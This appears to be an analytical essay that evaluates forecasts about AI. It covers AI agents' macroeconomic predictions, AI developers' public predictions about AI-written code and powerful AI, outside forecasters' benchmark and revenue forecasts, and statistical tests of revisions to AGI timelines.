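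The second test also compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team of agents based on the same model. In the team, one agent collected figures, another checked them independently, and a third reconciled the two sets. Zhao and colleagues divided the gap between each estimate and the consensus by that indicator's usual surprise, which is the typical gap between official figures and the consensus.

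| Forecaster | Average size of predicted surprise | Right direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.97 | 38% | −0.080 |
| Team of agents | 0.26 | 54% | +0.020 |

The actual surprises averaged 0.62, so the single agent's forecasts were further from the consensus than the official figures were. They were also usually off in the wrong direction.

A simple calculation shows how costly this is. If the predicted surprise is Q and the actual one is Y, the agent has a smaller squared error than the consensus when

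(Y − Q)² < Y², which means Q² < 2QY

To beat the consensus, the agent must get the direction right, and its predicted surprise must be less than twice the actual one. If every predicted surprise were 0.97 and every actual one 0.62, the agent would have to get the direction right 89% of the time. With predicted surprises of 0.26, it would need 60%. The team fell short of that too, but its larger predictions tended to have smaller errors, which partly explains why its score was still positive.

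The single agent's large departures from the consensus look like overreaction, but the agent may instead have known less than the economists. It was estimating the official figure, and Zhao and colleagues calculated the predicted surprise afterwards. Estimates from a less informed agent would scatter around the consensus in both directions, even if the agent never overreacted to news. A Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression could help distinguish between these explanations.

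Combining two estimates reduces random scatter, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but this can't fully explain the team's smaller departures. Averaging two independent estimates would reduce the typical departure by about 30%, and the team's was 73% smaller. The second test lasted only a month. The difference between the team and the single agent was not statistically significant on the score based on share prices, but it was significant on a second score, which directly compares predicted surprises with actual ones.

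GPT-5's written explanations show how an estimate can move too far. Zhao and colleagues could compare a calculation in the explanation with the final forecast in 604 cases, and the two differed in 69.5% of them. In one case, the agent started from a first-quarter GDP of $24,066 billion and an annual growth rate of 1.3%. It applied the whole year's growth to a single quarter and got $24,379 billion, when the correct result was about $24,144 billion. Because of mixed economic signals, it then chose to "shave modestly" and forecast $24,050 billion, a slight decline from the first quarter.

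### A jump in GPT-5's inflation estimate

On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of American inflation for the year to March rose from about 2.7% to about 3% within a few hours. The official figure, released two days later, was 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump to two announcements that day. Gasoline stocks had fallen by 1.59 million barrels, slightly more than the 1.40 million that analysts expected, and the minutes of the Federal Reserve's March meeting included a warning that inflation might turn out higher than expected.

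The timing makes this explanation plausible, but neither announcement contained much news about prices in March, which had already ended. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's model, which follows oil and gasoline prices, already gave an estimate in the correct range of 2.8% or more, so GPT-5 may have been late to use available information. The move may also have been random. The middle half of GPT-5's hourly estimates from 2 to 7 April covered a range of 0.4 percentage points, so a move of 0.3 was not unusual.

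The other agents had access to the same announcements. Qwen3-80B's last estimate was 2.7%, which was far too low, so it barely reacted to the rise in energy prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished slightly too high at 3.42%, and Qwen3-235B finished at 3.2%.

### Errors that the agents shared

When an indicator suddenly changed direction, all four agents tended to miss the change together. Zhao and colleagues give three examples, with monthly changes in percent.

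| Forecaster | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents stayed too close to the recent trend. The same tendency appeared in the stock-return experiments, but here it made the forecasts move too little. A forecaster who follows trends can seem to overreact or underreact, depending on what the series does next.

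Zhao and colleagues chose these examples for their large errors, so the examples don't show how often the agents miss a turning point. The economists also failed to predict the fall in industrial production, but they came close on durable goods and retail sales, so at least some of the necessary information existed before those releases. Averaging the four agents' forecasts would not have helped much. Their average for retail sales was +0.55%, less than a third of the actual rise.

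## Have AI developers' own predictions been too optimistic?

People disagree about whether Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code came true. Fortune (2026) called it largely true at Anthropic but inaccurate for code overall. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concludes that it was probably false even at Anthropic. On the forum LessWrong, the blogger jessicata marked it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

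The graders disagree more about what Amodei meant than about what happened. This problem is rare with forecasting agents, because each question they answer has a resolution rule and each answer includes a probability. When a developer's prediction lacks either, the tester has to supply it, and should do so before looking at the outcome.

### Turning a statement into a testable forecast

A test of a prediction should start from the speaker's exact words, because news reports often change them. In a March 2025 interview, Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. Three days later, a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) replaced "may" with "will". Ten months later, Fortune reported that he had predicted AI would write 90% of code in six to nine months, but he had said three to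 six.

Companies also reword their own predictions. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a web post about the same submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The first wording is compatible with any later date, so only the second would be false if powerful AI arrived later. The submission also says, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A tester who picked among these versions afterwards could choose whether to score Anthropic as right or wrong. The web post is the best version to score because it gives both an expectation and a closing date.

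Many statements about the future are not forecasts. A goal describes what a company is trying to do, and a company may set goals that it expects to miss half the time. A conditional statement counts as a forecast only if its condition holds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that tasks taking a skilled person days could come within reach of AI during the year "if this trend holds". No single outcome can contradict a statement that something "may" or "could" happen.

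Developers seldom state a probability, so it has to be inferred. Redwood Research reasons that someone who says "three to six months" probably has a median of about four and a half months, and would put the chance of success within six months at around 65%. If Amodei meant 65%, his failed prediction gets a Brier score of 0.42 (lower is better), compared with 0.90 if he meant 95%. One failure at 65% is weak evidence of bias. Redwood Research estimates that it would have gained a little over one bit of credit from the outcome, having given it slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did.

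The last step is to decide what would count as success. For the 90% prediction, the main choice is whose code to count.

| Code that counts | Share written by AI | Verdict for 10 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code at most other businesses | 20–40% in January 2026 | Missed |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | About 50% in October 2025 | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Unclear |

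The October figures are Redwood Research's estimates, based partly on conversations with Anthropic staff. Amodei made the prediction while answering a question about jobs, so he probably meant programming in general. The prediction is least accurate on that reading, but it also fails on the more generous one, which counts only code merged at Anthropic.

The prediction failed only narrowly, though. In May 2026, eight months after the deadline, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged code to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude's share of the lines written by people or models may be higher, because automatic tools produced some of the remaining code. For example, if Claude wrote 82% of all lines, people wrote 8% and automatic tools produced 10%, Claude's share would be 82 of every 90 lines, or 91%.

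Informal remarks by company staff are a poor substitute for such counts. In October 2025, Amodei said that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer pressed him, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to another article in Fortune (2026), but the figure Anthropic published four months later was lower.

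### Twelve predictions and their outcomes

The table applies these rules to twelve predictions from AI companies and people who work at them. Two are by Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and one is by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic; jessicata quotes all three. The wording of OpenAI's research goals comes from a livestream in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "plausible", as Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports. The two predictions about discoveries come from a November 2025 statement by OpenAI.

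| Made | Prediction | Deadline | Kind | Grade on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Amodei and colleagues: AI models will earn billions of dollars | 2024 | Recollection | Not scored |
| 2024 | Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Forecast | Missed |
| January 2025 | Altman: AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Possibility | Not scored |
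| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI will emerge | Early 2027 | Forecast | Open |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | 10 September 2025 | Forecast | Missed |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | 10 March 2026 | Possibility | Not scored |
| 2025 | Musk: AI smarter than any human at anything, "for sure" | End of 2026 | Forecast | Open, but very likely to miss |
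| 2025 | Schrittwieser: models will work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Forecast | Met early |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Goal | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal | Open |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Forecast | Met and far exceeded |
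| November 2025 | OpenAI: AI will make "more significant discoveries" | 2028 and beyond | Forecast | Met more than a year early |

OpenAI's forecasts about discoveries were too cautious. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proposed solution by one of its models to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This was more than a very small discovery, and it came almost sixteen months before 2028.

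Schrittwieser's forecast also came true early. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person twelve hours by about March 2026. The figure comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The model succeeded at tasks of that length half the time, so anyone who takes "work autonomously" to mean working reliably would judge the forecast more harshly.

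Altman's statement about agents shows why statements of possibility are better left unscored. He said only that agents might materially change companies' output, so he would not have been wrong even if no company had put an agent to work. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself. Agents therefore materially changed output at one company at least, but whether they did so at companies in general depends on what "materially" means.

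The prediction of a research intern deserves a cautious grade. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The definition allows this, but a stricter tester might have required the system to finish such tasks alone. OpenAI also wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the success itself, and no outsider has repeated the measurements.

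### Is powerful AI on schedule?

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI matters most for policy, and it hasn't been resolved yet. Anthropic describes systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person working on a computer, work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines. A commenter on jessicata's post points out that such systems would only need to do what Nobel Prize winners can do in a few days or weeks. They wouldn't need to make Nobel-level discoveries, which take years, so proving a famous theorem wouldn't settle the forecast.

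In a second post, from late 2025, Redwood Research proposes a clearer rule, under which the forecast is false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, the remote part of scientific research at most companies, or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% and puts its own at about 6%.

It also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the milestones that should come before it if progress is fairly smooth. This is a good way to test a distant forecast early, though Anthropic never endorsed them.

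| Date | Tasks AI should usually complete | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Those that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Those that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Those that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Full automation |

The March milestone seems to have been about right. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Redwood Research halves METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside AI companies, which leaves at least eight hours, or one working day. METR's tasks were too short to find the model's upper limit, so this measurement can't show whether the June milestone was right.

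The evidence on speed is less clear. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was four times as much, well above the 1.8 in the table. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains. By contrast, OpenAI's data show that agents often need help with tasks of four to eight hours, so they are far from doing many months of engineering alone. OpenAI also wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. On this evidence, powerful AI by early 2027 looks unlikely, but that deadline has not passed.

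Redwood Research's scepticism rested partly on a forecast that underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its post extrapolated METR's trend to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached at least that length by June.

### What a sign test can show

The sign test is the simplest check for a tendency to predict things too early. It counts how many predictions were too early and how many were too late, ignoring the size of the errors. If a forecaster is equally likely to err in either direction, the counts should resemble the results of a series of coin tosses.

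Of the resolved forecasts in the table, two gave dates that proved too early (Musk's 2024 forecast and Amodei's 90% forecast), and two came true ahead of the stated time (Schrittwieser's and OpenAI's on significant discoveries). The forecast of very small discoveries gave only a year, and the discoveries came within that year, so it counts as a tie. The test detects no bias, and that won't change if Musk's second forecast fails on 31 December, because three to two is the most even split possible with five untied forecasts.

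Even if all four forecasts had been too early, that would have been weak evidence of bias, because four flips of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in eight. This count also treats each deadline as the predicted date. People often leave a margin before a deadline, so early arrivals are somewhat more likely even when the forecaster is unbiased.

A dozen resolved forecasts would be only slightly better. At least ten of the twelve would have to err in the same direction to show bias at the 5% significance level, because a fair coin produces a split at least as uneven as ten to two 3.9% of the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to three 14.6% of the time. If developers' predictions are too early 70% of the time, twelve independent forecasts would reveal the bias only about a quarter of the time.

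Shared causes can also make unbiased developers look biased. For example, unbiased developers might make twelve predictions that all depend on the pace of AI progress. Half the time, progress is slower than they expected, and each prediction has an 85% chance of being too early. The other half of the time, progress is faster, and each has an 85% chance of being too late. At least ten of the twelve will err in the same direction about 74% of the time, and a tester who treated the predictions as independent would wrongly call the developers biased each time.

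Predictions from many different years, each scored after its deadline, would help more with this problem than additional predictions from the same year. Adding more from the same year won't solve it because the same unexpected events affect them all.

Developers' own reviews of their predictions can't settle whether those predictions were too optimistic. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how the previous three years had compared with his expectations. Amodei said the technology had advanced about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". Without a record of what he expected in 2023, nobody can check this. A two-year margin would also cover most errors in forecasts that look two or three years ahead.

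### Why bold predictions are the ones people remember

Every year, jessicata collects predictions about AI and grades those that have come due. The latest edition grades eleven predictions about 2025, made by people inside and outside AI companies. Eight overestimated AI progress, one underestimated it, one was correct and one was partly correct. One failed prediction was that AI would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test on which the best model scored 37.2%.

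The nine clear misses lean towards optimism (sign test, p = 0.04), but the form of the predictions makes such a result likely. Nine of the eleven predictions said that something would happen by a certain date. Such a prediction can miss only by being too early, because if the thing happens sooner than expected, a grader marks the prediction correct. The other two predicted a limit. Gary Marcus's forecast that no system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks was right, and jessicata's forecast underestimated AI.

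To find errors in both directions, a grader has to record when the event happened. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model from a particular OpenAI series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a later OpenAI model proposed a solution to one about eight months after the deadline.

People also remember some forecasts more than others. As jessicata warns, the list is a convenience sample, and people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress. The effect can be large. Suppose 200 people predict when AI will pass a test that it ends up passing in 2030, and their predictions are normally distributed around 2030 with a standard deviation of two years. If the press quotes only the ten earliest predictions, those will be about four years too early on average, even though the group as a whole is unbiased.

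The table of twelve predictions has the same weakness. It includes well-known statements because they are well known, rather than sampling at random from everything AI companies said in those years. Its early arrivals come from a search for predictions of several kinds, so the even split doesn't show that developers' errors balance out either. A fair sample would include every dated statement from a fixed set of documents, such as all of a company's policy submissions and its chief executive's interviews in a given year.

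### How outside forecasters did

People outside the companies have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The clearest case is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various subjects answered questions about threats to humanity. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

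| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes showed faster progress than the forecasters expected. Better language models raise scores on every such test, so the outcomes amount to far fewer than four independent surprises. But this dependence can't fully explain the surprises, because the chance that all four events happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. However strongly the events are correlated, the superforecasters' probability for all four could be at most 2.3%, and the experts' at most 8.6%.

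The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither group did better than simply extending the current trend.

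Later forecasts were closer to the actual results. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people at the end of 2024 and in early 2025 to predict AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents with experience in AI were fairly junior. The group was also unusually optimistic, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows the group's median forecasts for five benchmarks.

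| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average error is +6.6 points. Some respondents underestimated the Cybench score because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. That mistake was about what companies would report, so it is weak evidence of how well the respondents judged the technology.

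Respondents to the same survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models during the year. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, but only the rise in the weapons rating was a clear surprise. Many respondents had doubted that models could usefully help people without expertise.

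Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten predictions for 2026 in mid-January and scored them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five subjects, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In mathematics, the easier task was to solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, which several systems did with perfect scores. The harder task was to write a publishable paper from scratch. By August, AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but people doubted that it could write them up well enough, so Cotra judged that AI had met the spirit of this task but not its exact terms.

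AI had also clearly completed the easier game-playing task, by finishing a Pokémon game, and had probably completed the easier game-design task. Progress on video was on schedule. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and organising a wedding for 100 guests was far beyond it. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

The count alone supports that conclusion less strongly. Under the stated probabilities, AI would be expected to manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (80% of five plus 20% of five). By 13 August it had managed about four, counting the two doubtful cases, with more than four months left. If the tasks were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so it would take eight or more successes to show that the predictions were too cautious. Cotra's estimate of 30% to 50% also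 draws on how comfortably AI passed each task, which the count doesn't measure. Cotra notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI than most real work.

### Revenue, where forecasts ran too low

Revenue is the clearest case of forecasters underestimating AI's effect on the economy. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

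Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

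These were outsiders' forecasts. The companies' own projections are harder to test because firms usually share them with investors in private, and a projection that helps to raise money may be a sales pitch, a target or a deliberately safe number, each of which would bias it differently. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and others had predicted that AI models would earn billions of dollars within five years. They did, as the figure for December 2024 shows. But Amodei was recalling a successful prediction six years later and had a reason to remember it, so the table doesn't score it. A projection counts as evidence only if a document from the time records the amount, the year and whether it means annualised or total revenue.

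A better example of a testable economic forecast is Anthropic's projection, in its March 2025 submission, that by 2027 training a single leading model will require computing clusters that draw about five gigawatts of power. The tester only has to decide whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

### Are forecasts too low for capabilities and too high for their effects?

A popular explanation for this mixed record is that people underestimate how fast AI will gain abilities and overestimate how fast those abilities will change work and the economy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) formally tested a version of this explanation. Metaculus had offered prize money for accurate forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023.

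Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each quantity, and Prieto checked where in it the outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. Over all 69 questions, outcomes were spread about that evenly, but errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while forecasts of computing power and numbers of research papers were too high. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

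The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, but it supports only half of the explanation. Prieto points out that some of the other measures have little to do with AI's effects. The computing questions, for example, included some about the world's fastest supercomputers, many of which mainly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

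The table sets this test beside the later evidence.

| Source | Forecasts of capabilities | Forecasts of effects on work, the economy or society |
|---|---|---|
| Prieto | Benchmarks too low | Economic indicators slightly high, but not significantly |
| Forecasting Research Institute | All four AI outcomes too low | – |
| Epoch AI | Four of five benchmarks too low | Revenue much too low, public concern too high |
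| Planned Obsolescence | Mathematics well ahead of forecast | Organising events roughly as forecast |
| Developers | Discoveries too low, general superiority over people too high | Share of code and job losses too high |

The first half of the explanation holds up fairly well for benchmarks and mathematics, at least among outside forecasters. It doesn't hold for sweeping claims, such as Musk's, that AI would surpass people at everything. Companies can measure and train for a test score, but AI can't surpass people at everything until every remaining weakness is gone.

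Revenue is a large exception, because it grew far faster than even an optimistic group expected. But respondents to the same survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Small) reports that in May 2026 Altman said he had expected far more jobs to have vanished by then, and added, "I'm delighted to be wrong about this". He gave no earlier number to compare with the outcome, so we know the direction of his error but not its size.

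A company may pay for AI long before it reorganises around it, so sales and effects on work can diverge. Code output and productivity can diverge too. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. As Claude produced more code, human review became the new bottleneck. Redwood Research had expected that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have little value. Someone who correctly predicted AI's share of the code could therefore have badly overestimated its effect on the work.

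The pattern may also partly reflect who makes the forecasts. Outsiders have mostly answered numerical questions about benchmarks, while developers make broad public claims about jobs and superintelligence, and often stand to gain from bold ones. If developers are generally more optimistic than outsiders, forecasts of capabilities would look too low and forecasts of effects too high, even if neither group treated the two subjects differently.

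Only a comparison within one group of forecasters can separate these explanations. Of the studies here, only Prieto's test and the 2025 survey allow such a comparison, and their results conflict on the economy. AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026, so a third comparison will be possible once that year's outcomes are known.

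## Are changes in AI timelines predictable?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. Forecasters revise their timelines often, so analysts can test whether the revisions are predictable without waiting for AGI. During 2025, several prominent forecasters moved their dates later. In 2026, they moved them earlier, most sharply in November.

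### Why the expected date keeps moving later

Forecasters usually give a timeline as a median, the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose the true chance of arrival is 10% in every year that begins without AGI. The chance of waiting longer than t years is 0.9ᵗ, which falls to 50% after 6.6 years, so in January 2026 a rational forecaster would name the middle of 2032. If 2026 passes without AGI, the chance for each later year is still 10%, so in January 2027 the median is again 6.6 years away, in the middle of 2033.

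After five quiet years, this forecaster will have moved the date back by five years. Five quiet years had a 59% chance of happening from the start, so these revisions don't necessarily mean that the forecaster keeps making the same mistake.

The median still drifts later on average when we include the cases where AGI arrives. There is a 90% chance that the median moves one year later and a 10% chance that AGI arrives during the year, about 6.1 years before the old median. The average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6.1, or about 0.3 years later. Medians therefore don't have the martingale property, which is that today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. The mean arrival date does have this property, but forecasters seldom publish it, and it is not finite if AGI might never arrive.

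### From a median to a probability

The property also holds for the probability that AGI will arrive by one fixed date, so an analyst should convert each median into such a probability before testing the revisions. If the chance of arrival is constant over time, the conversion is

probability = 1 − 0.5^(d/m)

where d is the number of years until the fixed date and m the number of years until the median.

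Forecasters don't really believe in a constant chance, but the formula works fairly well near the median. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers and the probabilities of its arrival by fixed dates. The median was January 2029, from which the formula gives 63% by January 2030 and 91% by January 2035. Halstead's own probabilities were 60% and 80%. The fixed date should therefore be close to the medians, and the results are approximate.

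Medians can also make a change of mind look larger than it was. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the same group, gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. By early 2020, he had raised this to 40%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists these forecasts as medians of about 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points appears as a shift of about twenty years.

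### Two forecasters' revisions

The same post lists the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland over several years, with a reason for most of the changes. Both helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, which is different from their median. The AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and other newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing that most likely year with newer, median-based dates.

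The table shows both series from the end of 2024. The probabilities are calculated with the formula, counting a bare year as the middle of that year. The last row uses AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that both medians moved about 1.5 years earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Chance by end of 2030 | Lifland's median | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
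| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 81% | 2032 | 43% |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 71% | 2031 | 47% |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 57% | 2033 | 38% |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 54% | 2035 | 31% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 50% | January 2035 | 32% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 64% | Mid-2033 | 36% |

The passing of time explains only a small part of Kokotajlo's change during 2025; he had also come to expect slower progress. One quiet year would have moved his median back by one year, but it moved by about three and a half. A quiet year would also have lowered his probability from 81% to 75%, but it fell to 50%.

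Both forecasters have shortened their timelines twice since April. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described their timelines as slightly shorter. The change in November was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A median no later than the end of 2027 implies at least a 73% chance of arrival before 2029, so his probability rose by at least 23 percentage points in twelve weeks.

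### Did one revision predict the next?

The Nordhaus test, which regresses each revision on the previous one, is not informative here, with only four pairs of revisions for each forecaster. Using the probabilities in the table, the estimated slope is 1.0 for Kokotajlo (standard error 1.4) and −0.05 for Lifland (standard error 0.7). Lifland's 95% interval runs from about −3 to +3, which covers every plausible degree of smoothing or overreaction.

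The movement test, which compares squared changes in a probability with the fall in uncertainty, is no more decisive. Lifland's movement was 0.016, almost equal to the fall in uncertainty of 0.015. Kokotajlo's movement was 0.052, although he became less certain over the period. But as a rule of thumb, the test requires a total movement of at least 3, and the movements in the two series add up to 0.07.

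A simple test is to count how often a revision went in the same direction as the one before it. With the two later updates included, this happened in nine of twelve pairs, which looks like slow updating. If revisions were equally likely to continue or reverse direction, nine or more of the twelve pairs would match only 7% of the time.

However, a fair coin is the wrong comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts timelines, explains how his forecasts changed. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so many of his forecasts lay about halfway between the faster and slower trends. By the end of the year, he had adopted the faster one.

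Suppose a rational forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the fast trend is real, and each quarter brings a signal that is right 70% of the time. A first signal in favour of the fast trend raises the probability to 70%. The next signal has a 58% chance of pointing the same way, which would raise the probability to 84.5%, and a 42% chance of returning it to 50%. The average is still 70%, as rationality requires, but the forecast is more likely to keep rising than to reverse because a reversal would be larger. At 58% per pair, nine or more matches out of twelve would occur about 19% of the time even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't because Kokotajlo and Lifland work together.

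The answer also depends on the interval between forecasts, so a claim that timelines are predictable should specify one. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, and then moved later twice. From one statement to the next, most of his revisions went in the same direction as the one before. But if we use only the medians from early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026, the second revision reverses the first.

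### Did forecasters move together?

The widest comparison of individual timelines is FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026). It plots medians for 13 people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself at four approximate dates from 2023 to April 2026. The people include Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind.

| Period | Direction of most revisions | Named examples and exceptions |
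|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Sooner | Tamay Besiroglu was an exception |
| During 2025 | Later | Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved later; only Todd moved sooner |
| January to April 2026 | Sooner | Everyone who revised moved sooner |

The comparison supports the impression that timelines move in waves, but it doesn't contain 15 independent pieces of evidence. If any two forecasters' revisions have a correlation of 0.5, then 15 forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones. The comparison also includes only forecasters with at least two precise forecasts, and someone whose view hasn't changed has less reason to publish a second one. The claim that everyone who revised their forecast in early 2026 moved it earlier doesn't cover forecasters who published no update.

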